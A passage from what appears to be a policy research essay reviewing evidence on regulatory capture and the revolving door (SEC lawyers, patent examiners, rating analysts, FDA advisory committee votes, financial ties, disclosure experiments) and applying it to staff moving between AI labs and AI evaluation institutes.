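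Much of the data on career moves already exists. Firms such as Revelio Labs track hiring across the technology industry, and many AI researchers have public profiles. It is harder to get a full list of the institutes' staff, including those who left for a university or stayed in government. Without that list, a researcher will find only the people who became prominent at labs.

### What a count leaves out

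Counting moves is difficult partly because researchers differ on which ones to include. *Rethinking revolving door research*, a review of datasets compiled outside universities, notes that some researchers count only moves into lobbying or government relations, while others include far more. Press coverage concentrates on famous people, although most moves are lower in the bureaucracy. In AI, then, the press will probably report a senator's aide joining a lab but may miss the departure of a test engineer who knows the weaknesses of a rival's model.

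A search's starting point also limits what it can show. The same review cites a study of Australian tobacco lobbyists, almost half of whom had held government positions before or after working for the industry. This shows that tobacco companies drew heavily on people with government experience, but not that many officials joined tobacco companies. If 20 of 40 lobbyists had been officials, for example, they could have come from a civil service of 100,000 people, nearly all of whom never worked in the industry. Lists of former officials at AI companies have the same limitation.

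A count of departures needs a comparison group. Suppose six of an AI institute's 50 evaluators join labs over two years. If six of 50 university researchers with similar skills do the same, working at the institute may not have made the evaluators any more attractive to labs. If only one does, the institute job apparently made a difference. Labs may have valued the evaluators' testing skill, confidential knowledge of competitors or contacts, or been grateful for a gentle report. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at the evaluators' work.

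A low count of officials leaving for industry would not be reassuring, because a regulator could stop every exit and still leave industry influence in place. An official who went easy on a lab but failed to get a job there appears in the data as having stayed. So does one who never wanted to leave but had come to share the industry's outlook, and so does one who kept shares in the company.

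## Studies that compare officials' careers with their decisions

Researchers have matched officials' individual decisions with their later jobs to see whether the officials favoured future employers. The results seem to conflict. American government securities lawyers who left for the most relevant private firms had been tougher than their colleagues, while American patent examiners were lenient towards the firms that later hired them.

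Distinguishing general toughness from firm-specific favour makes these results easier to reconcile. General toughness is how strict an official is with all the firms they oversee, while firm-specific favour is treating one firm more gently than comparable firms. An official can be stricter than most colleagues and still favour one firm, so evidence about general toughness doesn't settle whether officials favour a future employer.

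### Lawyers at the US securities regulator

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sues companies that mislead investors. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) used court records to identify 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false financial accounts between 1990 and 2007. When the researchers finished collecting data in 2011, 196 of the lawyers still worked at the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms and 37 had gone elsewhere. Law firms defend companies against the SEC, so a lawyer who hoped to join one might have had a reason to go easy on its clients.

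The researchers measured toughness by how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. They did not consider whether the SEC won, because 93% of the cases ended in a settlement, which can mean that either the company or the SEC gave in.

Lawyers who left for law firms had collected more money in cases where the SEC collected any, but they did not differ reliably from the rest on the other measures. The pattern was clearer when the researchers scored each of these lawyers by how many times their new firm had defended a client in the sample. A lawyer who joined Latham & Watkins, for example, scored six. One extra appearance, roughly the step from the middle of the group of leavers to its upper quarter, was associated with 28% higher damages. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8% more likely, and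 a charge against the chief executive 7.4% more likely. The firms that most often faced the SEC had apparently hired its tougher lawyers, as the schooling hypothesis predicts.

Parts of this result are fragile. The finding on chief executives just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The finding on damages is no longer significant when the researchers rank law firms by prestige instead of counting their SEC cases.

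Enforcement looked weaker in some groups. Among lawyers who went to the specialist firms, the cases of those based at the SEC's Washington headquarters had led to criminal proceedings less often. Damages were also lower when the defending law firms employed many former SEC lawyers, which suggests that some lawyers influence their old colleagues after they leave. The abstract of the published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), gives both findings as evidence of favour-seeking. But each appeared in only one of the three measures of enforcement. The researchers examined six situations in which the temptation should have been greatest, which makes at least 18 comparisons, and about one in 20 comparisons will cross the 5% threshold by chance when there is no real effect.

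One of those situations was a lawyer's last year at the SEC, when talks with a new employer may already be under way. Lawyers were less likely to charge a chief executive in that year. However, only 15 of the leavers had worked on cases both in that year and earlier, and the researchers found no difference between these lawyers' records in the two periods.

It is also unclear whether the prospect of a job made lawyers work harder or whether talented lawyers both won more and received better offers. The result held when the researchers controlled for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving. The distinction matters for a ban on such moves, although the researchers say it may not matter for policy because the SEC got tough enforcement either way. A ban would weaken enforcement if the prospect of a job caused the effort, but the lawyers already at the SEC would work as well as before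 if talent explains the pattern.

A larger gap in the study is that the researchers could observe lawyers only after the SEC had decided to sue, and the most valuable favour to a company may be to drop an investigation quietly. They tested for this indirectly, using cases with so much press coverage that the SEC could hardly avoid suing. Any leniency in those cases would have had to appear in the charges, and the researchers found no sign of it. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, was not fully reassured. He told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff "long before an investigation got to the litigation stage". Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still considered the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

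The study also could not test whether lawyers favoured specific firms, so its results concern only general toughness. None of the 336 lawyers joined a law firm they had opposed in court. Only four joined a firm that had shared a defence with one they had opposed, and in three of those cases the shared defence came after the lawyer had left.

Law firms also have an unusual interest in tough enforcement, because it brings them clients. A company under investigation gains nothing from a strict regulator, except perhaps the chance to hire someone who knows how the regulator thinks.

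### Patent examiners and their future employers

The strongest evidence that officials favour particular firms comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent covers. Many leave after a few years for the law firms that file applications. After two years an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn as much as $160,000. Supervisors have to approve junior examiners' decisions but rarely have time to check them. The examiner and the law firm also see each other's names on the office's letters, so the firm knows who granted or rejected its application.

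In their working paper *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018, revised 2024), Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. They compared each examiner's decisions on applications from the future employer with those on applications from other firms. They also accounted for some firms winning more patents from all examiners.

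Suppose a patent examiner approves 75% of applications from the law firm that will later hire them and 65% of those from other firms. Colleagues who never join that firm approve 67% of its applications and 63% of the others. The firm's advantage is 10 points with its future employee and 4 points with the other examiners, so the apparent favour is 6 points. A strict examiner or a very good law firm cannot alone produce this difference, because the comparison accounts for both.

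The gap would still be misleading if examiners could choose their own work. An examiner who wanted to please a firm could pick its best applications and approve them, and the public would lose nothing. This is unlikely because the office sends each application to a small group of specialists in that technology and then, in effect, assigns it at random within the group. Earlier researchers had also found that examiners do not specialise in more or less valuable applications. A firm's applications should therefore be no easier to approve, on average, when they reach the examiner it will later hire than when they reach other examiners. Few regulators assign work this way. Their managers usually assign staff to companies deliberately, so a lenient decision may just reflect an easy case.

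Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted patents to their future employers 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often, depending on the controls. The overall grant rate was 63%. Examiners were also more likely to grant patents to other firms that might have hired them. With the strictest controls, the grant rate was about 5 points higher for other firms in the same postal district as the eventual employer.

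Even with random assignment, an examiner may grant more patents to a future employer without doing it a favour. The firm may write its applications in a style that the examiner finds clear, which would win it more patents and also make it seem a pleasant place to work. Tabakovic and Wollmann have two good answers to this objection. The first is that the gap averaged 7.4 points in years when private employers were adding few jobs and 16 points in years of strong growth. The reward for pleasing an employer changes with the job market, but an examiner's taste in writing should not.

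Their other answer relies on where examiners went to college. Examiners tend to take jobs near their old colleges, and those who later left the office had granted more patents to law firms near their colleges. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern, so loyalty to a home region is an unlikely explanation. Because examiners went to college before joining the office, their dealings with a firm could not have created the preference for that location.

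The patents also looked weaker. An examiner usually makes an applicant narrow an invention's broadest claim by adding about 65 words. Applicants that later hired their examiner had added between 11.5 and 13.9 fewer words. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents than comparable patents did. If those firms had filed better applications, one would expect more citations. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and the text of the claims contained errors that the researchers could not correct, but both results are consistent with the findings on grant rates.

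Tabakovic and Wollmann conclude that their results are consistent with regulatory capture. They do not claim that anyone made a deal, since an examiner may simply avoid annoying someone who could soon consider their job application. They also do not recommend a cooling-off period. When the examiners who later left handled applications from firms other than their future and possible employers, the patents they granted received 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents did. A rule that kept such people from joining the office could lower the quality of its other decisions.

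### Credit-rating analysts can be accurate and biased

Credit-rating agencies are private companies that judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Their analysts often leave for the companies they have rated or for the banks that sell rated securities. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, requires the agencies to disclose when analysts move to companies they helped rate. Researchers can use these disclosures to check what the analysts did before they left.

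*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of the other companies they rated. Market prices indicated that the inflated ratings were also less informative about a company's credit. The inflation was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation in ratings, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann. According to deHaan and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper found that analysts who joined a company they had rated were usually tough raters until their last year. That timing fits an exchange of favours better than cultural capture, which should inflate ratings more gradually.

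Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, tested both how well analysts at the rating agency Moody's performed in general and whether they favoured particular firms. She studied 245 analysts and 24,406 ratings they gave between 2000 and 2009 to securities backed by pools of loans. Of these analysts, 27% went on to a prestigious investment bank that sold securities Moody's rated, and 13% went to one whose securities they had rated themselves.

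Kempf measured accuracy by how much Moody's later had to correct each rating. A separate team made the corrections, so analysts could not hide their own mistakes. She compared people who rated the same type of security at the same time, because some securities were much harder to judge than others. An analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average was 5.5 percentage points more likely to be hired by a bank, an increase of 78%. General optimism made no difference, but analysts who were optimistic about one bank's securities were more likely to get a job at that bank.

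The banks therefore rewarded good work and, to some extent, favours to themselves. To test whether the prospect of a job also improved the work, Kempf used changes in that prospect that did not depend on the analyst's skill. One test used sudden changes in the number of banking jobs, and the other used the departures of analysts who had started in the same year but rated other kinds of securities. Both tests compared the same analysts at different times. An increase of one standard deviation in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38% to 44%.

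These estimates assume that the changes affected accuracy only through job prospects. But a colleague's departure might change an analyst's workload, and a banking boom might make some securities easier to rate. In an earlier version of the paper, Kempf (2017) addressed the second possibility with a related test. When more banks were about to start selling a type of security, accuracy improved mainly among analysts who were likely to change careers. If the securities had become easier to rate, everyone's accuracy should have improved.

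Kempf argued in the same version that the revolving door was probably not a main cause of the bad ratings before the financial crisis. Analysts were almost four times as likely to be hired soon by a bank whose securities they were not rating as by one whose securities they were rating. Most of them therefore had more to gain from a reputation for accuracy than from pleasing one bank.

Studies of stock analysts, which Kempf summarises, are less encouraging. Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy found that analysts who became company directors had been too sympathetic to management and had performed worse than other analysts. The companies that appointed them seem to have valued sympathy more than expertise. Lourie found that analysts who were about to join a company they covered became more optimistic about it and more pessimistic about other companies. If officials behave the same way, they may harm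 their future employer's rivals as well as the public.

### What happens at the firm afterwards

Shive and Forster, whose study supplied the terms "quid pro quo" and "regulatory schooling", found that financial firms took significantly less risk after hiring former regulators. Kempf interprets this as a sign that the firms wanted expertise in managing risk. The result is encouraging, but a firm that has already decided to become more cautious might hire a former regulator to carry out that decision. The result also doesn't show how the official treated the firm while still in government, since someone who had been lenient with a bank could later manage its risks well.

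There is similar evidence about the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American companies. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires by improving audit quality* describes research by Hendricks, Landsman and Peña-Romera. They used LinkedIn to identify 104 people who had done inspection work at the PCAOB and then taken senior posts at the 11 largest audit firms, and compared these moves with the results of 2,361 inspections. Firms hired more former PCAOB staff after bad inspection reports, and those that hired more had fewer faults in later reports, though not in the year the recruits arrived.

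That delay suggests that the recruits needed time to improve the firm's audits. But the number of recorded faults could also fall without much better auditing. Former inspectors know which audits their old colleagues tend to choose and what they look for, so they could help the firm pass inspections, and their friends at the PCAOB might treat the firm more gently.

A change in the regulator can distort the same figures. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asks whether relaxed oversight explains the latest good results. It also notes that these results are one of the few objective measures of audit firms' performance. When the regulator produces the measure, good results can reflect either a captured regulator or a well-behaved industry.

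### Officials who come from industry

There is less evidence on entry, and most of it concerns senior officials. *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks* (Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues, 2023) examines the boards of national bank supervisors. Its sample included 185 executives at 13 authorities in the EU's ten largest economies between 2002 and 2019, according to IWH (2024), a German economic research institute. Forty per cent of them had worked in finance.

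Appointing a former finance professional generally made no difference to banks' market value, capital or growth. But when a bank's own former employee joined the board that directly supervised it, the bank's share price rose briefly. Colonnello and colleagues think investors were responding more to the bank's closeness to its new supervisor than to the appointee's skill. The rise is weak evidence that the bank received any favours, because it shows only what investors expected and it soon faded.

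The study also shows how much such findings can depend on the analysis. In an earlier abstract, Colonnello and colleagues linked former finance executives on a supervisor's board to lower bank capital and faster growth in the years before the euro area centralised its banking supervision. They took this as a sign of leniency. The abstract of the version in press, listed by Colonnello and Sclip, no longer makes that claim. Anyone who cites the paper as proof that former bankers are lenient supervisors is relying on the earlier version.

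The best evidence on people who handle cases again comes from the SEC. deHaan and colleagues studied 666 pairings of a lawyer with a case and knew the lawyer's earlier career in 195 of them. In 141 of those, the lawyer had come from a private law firm. These lawyers were neither tougher nor more lenient than the others, even if their old firm often defended clients against the SEC. With so few observations, the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The comparison also covered all of a lawyer's cases, so it could not show whether the lawyer was more lenient toward the old firm's clients.

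Older research on the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, found more bias. Gormley (1979) and Cohen (1986) concluded that commissioners who had worked in the industry were more supportive of its interests. Dal Bó objected that the effect of a commissioner's career is hard to separate from that of their party. If one party appoints more people from business and its commissioners also prefer lighter regulation on principle, former industry staff will vote for industry more often even if their old jobs had no effect on them. Separating these effects would require comparing commissioners of the same party, and a commission with few seats provides few such comparisons.

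### How the results fit together

The four main studies of exit measured different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Officials | General performance | Treatment of the future employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| deHaan and colleagues | SEC trial lawyers | Tougher if they later joined specialist defence firms | Not tested, as nobody joined a firm they had opposed |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Patent examiners | Slightly more generous, but with better-cited patents | More patents, with broader claims and fewer citations |
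| Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia | Credit-rating analysts | No inflated ratings for other companies | Inflated ratings |
| Kempf | Analysts at Moody's | Accurate analysts got more bank jobs | Optimism about a bank's securities made a job there more likely |

Kempf noted in 2017 that findings about the revolving door tend to vary with what researchers compare. Those who compare everyone who leaves with everyone who stays, as Lucca and colleagues did for bank regulators, tend to find that the revolving door is harmless or useful. Those who look at an official's dealings with the firm that later hired them tend to find favours. Kempf's own data contained both effects, so the two sets of findings need not conflict.

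The balance depends on how much of an official's work involves likely employers. Suppose the hope of an industry job makes an official stricter with everyone by *g* points, but softer on likely employers by *f* points. If likely employers account for a share *s* of the official's cases, average toughness changes by

*g* − *s* × *f*.

In the following examples, *g* is 4, *f* is 10, and the official's motives stay the same. Only the share of cases that involve likely employers changes. At 3%, the official is 3.7 points stricter on average, and a researcher who looks only at averages will conclude that the revolving door works well. At 40%, the effects cancel out. At 100%, the official is 6 points softer.

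Employers' preferences also matter, and the studies that deHaan and colleagues review reach different conclusions about them. Spiller (1990) found that regulators who had served in more lenient periods were more likely to get industry jobs, while Glaeser and colleagues (2000) argued that enforcement officials do better with a reputation for being aggressive.

More recent writers have explained the mixed results by differences between agencies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) contrasts agencies where researchers saw signs of bias or capture, including the patent office, with others where they were more positive. The agencies do differ, but researchers also measured different things at each. A study of only the overall quality of the patents that departing examiners granted would make the patent office look like a success for the revolving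 door. We can't say that the SEC is less prone to favours than the patent office until researchers observe how SEC staff treat their own future employers.

### Which settings resemble AI evaluation

Credit rating is the closest match to AI evaluation. Analysts and AI evaluators both make technical judgements about products from a small group of companies, know the people who made them and can move to those companies for more money. The match is closer still for private AI evaluators paid by the developers they evaluate, because companies also pay rating agencies to rate their securities. But Moody's analysts could also move to banks they had not recently rated, and most of those who left did so. A government evaluator who tests models from all five main developers has no such option within frontier AI, so *s* in the formula is close to one. Kempf's evidence that job prospects improve accuracy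 may still apply, but the evaluator would be building a reputation for accuracy with the same companies they were tempted to please.

In the patent study, examiners were generous to possible employers near the firm that eventually hired them, and more so when jobs were plentiful. Most frontier developers are recruiting heavily, so an evaluator might go easy on all of them without having a particular employer in mind. The risk should be lower than with patents, which examiners mostly decide on alone and out of sight. A team usually evaluates a model, and its work may attract wide attention, at least if the institute publishes it.

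The SEC results apply less well to AI testing. They come from court cases in which officials deal with a company through its law firm, whereas AI developers hire evaluators directly. The results are more relevant to the EU AI Office, whose staff may now help to fine developers and could later join the law firms that defend them. Studies of AI evaluators would still miss some decisions, as the SEC study did. An evaluator who decides not to test whether a model can deceive its supervisors leaves no lenient result for a researcher to find, just as an SEC lawyer who drops an investigation leaves no court record.

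The European study is the closest comparison for someone who moves from a lab to the head of an AI institute. It gives no strong reason to expect supervision to soften generally. However, it measured bank capital, growth and share prices, and there is no agreed measure of an AI developer's safety. The votes at the Federal Communications Commission are a less close comparison, since AI institutes mostly produce technical findings and their staff do not vote on rules.

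An AI institute would probably make too few decisions to repeat the patent study on its own staff. A basic comparison needs about 340 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 63% and 73%. An institute that tested 20 models a year would need about 34 years to collect the 680 decisions for both groups. It could learn more by having a second team repeat some of the tests without seeing the first team's conclusions, much as Moody's had a separate team correct its ratings. The second team would have to include people who did not expect to work for the same lab as the first team's members.

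## Financial ties and loyalty: advisory votes, surveys and experiments

An official making a decision about a company may hope for its money later or may already have it, through shares, consulting fees or a seat on one of its boards. Most of the evidence on existing ties comes from the committees of outside experts that advise the American drug regulator, the FDA. Members declare their financial interests before a meeting and then vote on the record, so researchers can compare their interests with their votes.

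Members of FDA advisory committees are mostly academics and practising doctors, so they resemble an AI institute's outside advisers more than its staff. The FDA doesn't have to follow their advice, but their votes matter. AJMC, a medical news outlet, reported one researcher's finding that the FDA declined to approve 67% of drugs that received a negative vote.

### How advisers with industry ties voted

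Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voter declared a financial tie to a company that the discussion could affect. Members stood aside completely only 22 times.

The researchers could use yes-or-no votes on a particular drug from only 76 of the meetings. Removing everyone with a financial tie would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have reversed any result. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* overstated how much the researchers could test by reporting that no result would have changed at any of the 221 meetings.

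Lurie and colleagues also compared members who sat in the same meeting. Members with any financial tie were 10% more likely than those without one to vote for the drug. This difference came from members with ties to a competitor of the sponsor, the company seeking approval. They were 20% more likely to vote for the drug, even though its approval could reduce the competitor's sales. Members with ties to the sponsor did not differ reliably from their colleagues.

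The researchers offered three possible explanations. The comparison for sponsors relied on only 11 meetings, so it could easily have missed an effect. The FDA may also have screened out members with the most serious ties to sponsors. Finally, a tie to any drug company may be a sign that a member already thinks well of the industry. In that case, the votes reflect something closer to cultural capture than to greed, and making members sell their shares would not change their votes.

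The FDA drew a different conclusion from the same data. It argued that a member with a tie to a competitor benefits financially from voting against the drug, so the members had tended to vote against their own financial interests. It then commissioned a larger study from a consultancy. Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009), in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, extended the data to early 2008 and added committees on medical devices and biological products. They found no evidence that having a financial interest made members more likely to vote in its favour.

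The FDA's test is right for detecting favours to a particular company. But it would miss an adviser who is too generous to every company, because it counts votes for a competitor's product as votes against the adviser's own interest. An AI regulator should worry about bias towards the whole industry as well as bias towards one company.

Lurie still called the relationship "small" in testimony published by CSPI (2024), the consumer group he had since joined. But a small average effect can decide a close vote. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, which fell outside Lurie's sample, members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the votes of the members who had received fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Pink Sheet's *Cancer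 Accelerated Approval On Trial* describes a review of cancer drugs in which members with conflict-of-interest waivers voted to keep the disputed uses on the market more than three-quarters of the time, and other members two-thirds of the time. Excluding the members with waivers would have changed one of the six results.

### Ties to one firm and ties to several

In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. This much larger dataset allowed her to distinguish members whose only ties were to the sponsor from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors.

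Members overall had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor, according to The Incidental Economist's *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014). The chance was 63% for members with ties only to the sponsor, and 84% for those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor and for none of its competitors. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties.

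Pham-Kanter reported these differences as odds ratios. The odds of a favourable vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. An odds ratio of 2 would mean a tie doubles those odds. The ranges in the table are rough 95% intervals calculated from her published p-values.

| Member's tie | Odds ratio against members with no ties | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 1.04 to 2.1 |
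| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.8 to 1.75 |
| Advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 1.6 to 15 |

The range for members with several ties includes 1.49, the estimate for members with ties only to the sponsor, so the two groups may not differ at all. The results therefore don't show that a second tie cancels out the first. The advisory-board result is much larger but very uncertain. From a starting point of a 52% chance of a favourable vote, its range runs from about 64% to 94%.

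If the difference between one tie and several is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that people with several ties may depend less on any one company, or may be more expert or more sceptical to begin with. Only the first explanation would justify treating several ties as a safeguard. She also warned that a biased adviser could collect ties to other companies to look like an independent expert.

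The type of tie may matter more than the number. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), a press release from the journal's publisher, the Milbank Memorial Fund, reports that members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it alone were also more likely to vote in its favour. Members who received speaking or similar fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties. In a later talk that AJMC reported, Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Kanter, said that an advisory role or ownership stake raised the chance of a favourable vote from 50% to 85%.

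Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence on whether members' ties affected their votes. The evidence that ties affect votes is therefore reasonably good for close ties to a single company but weak for financial ties in general.

Even a strong association would not prove that the money changed anyone's vote. A company may invite a doctor onto its advisory board because the doctor already likes its drug. Similar selection can also occur among members of the public who speak at the committees' meetings. Gentilini and colleagues found that speakers with financial ties were consistently more likely to support the drug, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 instances in which sponsors had flown a speaker to a meeting. Companies have little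 reason to pay for a critic's travel, so much of the difference in support probably comes from whom they choose to fund.

### What this suggests about shares in a lab

An official who keeps shares in the AI lab they used to work for has the kind of tie that Pham-Kanter found most worrying, an ownership stake in a single company. The sums could also be much larger. In Lurie's study, only 30% of the investments for which committee members and consultants disclosed a value were above $25,000, whereas a long-serving lab employee may hold shares worth millions. The drug studies don't show how much more a stake of that size would influence someone.

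Spreading the same money across several labs would remove only part of the problem. Suppose one official has $3 million in lab A, and another has $1 million in each of labs A, B and C. A decision that favours A raises A's share price by 4% and lowers B's and C's by 2% each. The first official gains $120,000, while the second breaks even, gaining $40,000 on A and losing $20,000 on each of the others. But if the regulator weakens a test that every lab must pass and all three share prices rise by 2%, both officials gain $60,000.

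A regulator with a broad holding therefore has no financial reason to favour one lab over another, but still has one to be lenient with all of them. Pham-Kanter's result for members with several ties is little evidence against general leniency, because each vote concerned one sponsor's product. But many decisions about frontier AI, such as which dangerous capabilities to test for, affect every developer at once.

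Research on clinical trials also suggests that shares deserve particular attention. *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* (2017) found that trials were more likely to report a favourable result if an author owned shares in the company that funded the trial, with an odds ratio of 3.53. Grants, personal fees and employment showed no reliable association. But researchers who expect a drug to work have good reason to buy shares in its maker, which may partly explain the association with share ownership.

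The same uncertainty applies to former lab staff. Someone may have joined a lab because they thought its approach to safety was the best available, and may still think so after selling every share. If belief explains most of the bias, divestment would barely change the official's judgement. It would still remove the chance to profit from a decision, and other labs would not have to guess at the official's motives.

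### Payments that arrive after the vote

Declarations before a meeting cannot include money offered afterwards. *Hidden Conflicts?* (Piller, 2018), an investigation for *Science*, examined 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs approved between 2008 and 2014. It found that 66 of them later received money for travel, consulting or research from the makers of those drugs or from competing companies. Forty received more than $10,000, and seven more than $1 million. The payment data came from a federal database for 2013 to 2016, according to Medical Xpress (2018).

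Axios (2018) summarised the investigation as showing that drug companies rewarded advisers who had helped them. They may have, and an adviser who had seen colleagues paid would not need an explicit promise. But a payment after a vote does not prove that the vote led to it, because companies and the FDA both want to work with leading specialists. In a 2007 survey cited by The Incidental Economist, 94% of American doctors had some financial relationship with industry, though often only gifts. A better test would compare advisers with equally prominent specialists who never sat on a committee, and advisers who voted for a drug with those who voted against it. Payments from competitors are particularly hard to interpret as a reward, since those companies may have preferred a different vote.

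In April 2025 the FDA turned to a more visible connection, announcing that it would stop employees of the companies it regulates from serving as official members of its committees, where the law allowed. They can still attend and present their views, and MedTech Dive reported that the agency might make exceptions in "rare circumstances". The directive probably changed few votes, because the company representatives had no vote. BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'* notes that a 1997 law requires some industry involvement. The directive does not cover academics who vote while owning shares in the sponsor or receiving its consulting fees, the situation Pham-Kanter's results concern.

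At the same time, the FDA promised to give a larger role to patients and caregivers, who may have industry ties of their own. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to representatives whose advocacy groups receive money from drug companies. An AI agency that replaced lab staff with people from civil society would likewise have to ask who funds their organisations.

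Excluding everyone with a tie can rule out useful advisers, because the qualifications that make them useful also attract companies, as the Searle Civil Justice Institute observes. Lurie and colleagues thought the FDA could still exclude everyone with a tie, because seven of its 16 committees had kept the rate of declared ties at or below 20%. An AI agency might find this harder, because frontier AI has far fewer specialists to choose from than medicine does.

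### Surveys of inspectors and supervisors

Some researchers have asked officials what they think of the industry, which voting records can't show. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), by Makkai and Braithwaite, used data from Australian nursing-home inspectors to examine whether capture is one attitude or several. They found three that varied separately. Inspectors could identify with the industry, sympathise with the problems that homes faced in meeting standards, or lack toughness about enforcement.

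Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Identification and sympathy were stronger among inspectors who wanted a future job in industry, but having come from industry predicted neither. The finding about former senior managers is a reason to be cautious about putting a lab's former executive in charge of enforcement, but it offers little evidence about an engineer who ran tests there.

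Neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' careers explained much about how tough the inspectors were in practice. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends largely on an official's situation, and that restricting appointments from or to the industry is a flawed policy. Their evidence supports the claim that background is a poor predictor of toughness more strongly than the claim that restrictions have no value. An inspector's background could have little effect because managers and written standards leave little room for personal attitudes. It might matter more in a new AI institute where evaluators decide what to test.

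They also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. This fits the schooling hypothesis if industry wanted their skills, but the inspectors may also have left out of frustration. Either way, these departures can make an agency more lenient over time even if no one changes their mind.

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, surveyed Dutch financial supervisors and found that those who identified more strongly with the financial sector performed their supervisory tasks less well. This is closer to a direct test of cultural capture than most of the evidence, because they measured identification itself instead of inferring it from supervisors' careers. But the survey can't show whether identification weakens supervision or whether people who struggle as supervisors feel more attached to the sector they came from or hope to join.

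The two surveys' findings are compatible, because one compared attitudes with enforcement and the other compared identification with job performance more broadly. They suggest that an agency would learn more by checking how its staff work than by rejecting everyone with an industry background. A questionnaire would also screen recruits poorly, because applicants to an AI institute could easily guess the preferred answers.

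### Does a professional identity change behaviour?

Experimenters can make an identity more prominent in people's minds, which partly makes up for surveys' inability to assign identities at random. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, did this with employees of a large international bank. Some first answered questions about their work at the bank, while the others answered unrelated questions. All then tossed a coin in private and reported the results, knowing that certain results earned money.

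The researchers could not tell whether a particular person had lied, but they could detect cheating in a group by comparing its reported wins with the number expected by chance. If 100 people toss a coin ten times each and claim 600 winning tosses, some of them have almost certainly cheated, because about 500 would be normal. The bankers who had been thinking about their work reported more wins than the other bankers. People from other industries did not become more dishonest after similar questions about their own jobs. Cohn and colleagues concluded that something in the bank's professional culture encouraged dishonesty.

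Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with bankers elsewhere and did not find the same effect. The original result may have been specific to one bank or country, or due to chance. It is therefore weak evidence that bankers in general become less honest when they think about their profession, and even weaker evidence about people who work at AI labs.

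Even if the result held everywhere, it would be limited evidence about regulators. The participants still worked in banking and cheated for their own gain, whereas a former lab employee at a public institute has a new employer, new colleagues and a new professional role. The experiment can show that a reminder of someone's job changes their behaviour for a few minutes, but the concern about the revolving door depends on how long loyalty to a former employer lasts.

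### Why disclosure is a weak remedy

Disclosure is a popular response to conflicts of interest because it is cheap and lets the regulator keep the expert. It relies partly on people recognising which interests could influence them, and doctors are bad at this. The Incidental Economist describes a study in which only 5% of radiation oncologists thought gifts might affect them, while a third thought gifts would affect their colleagues. In another study, doctors attended all-expenses-paid events about new drugs. Of those interviewed, 85% said such invitations would not influence them, but their prescriptions for the drugs nearly tripled.

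Disclosure can also make the advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers with a better view suggested a value to them. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, and others if it was too high. The experimenters told only some participants about this conflict.

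Advisers with a conflict of interest gave higher suggestions than those without one, and their suggestions were higher still when the participant knew about the conflict. The researchers proposed that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or because they feel that a warning has made exaggeration fair. Participants did discount the advice, but not by enough.

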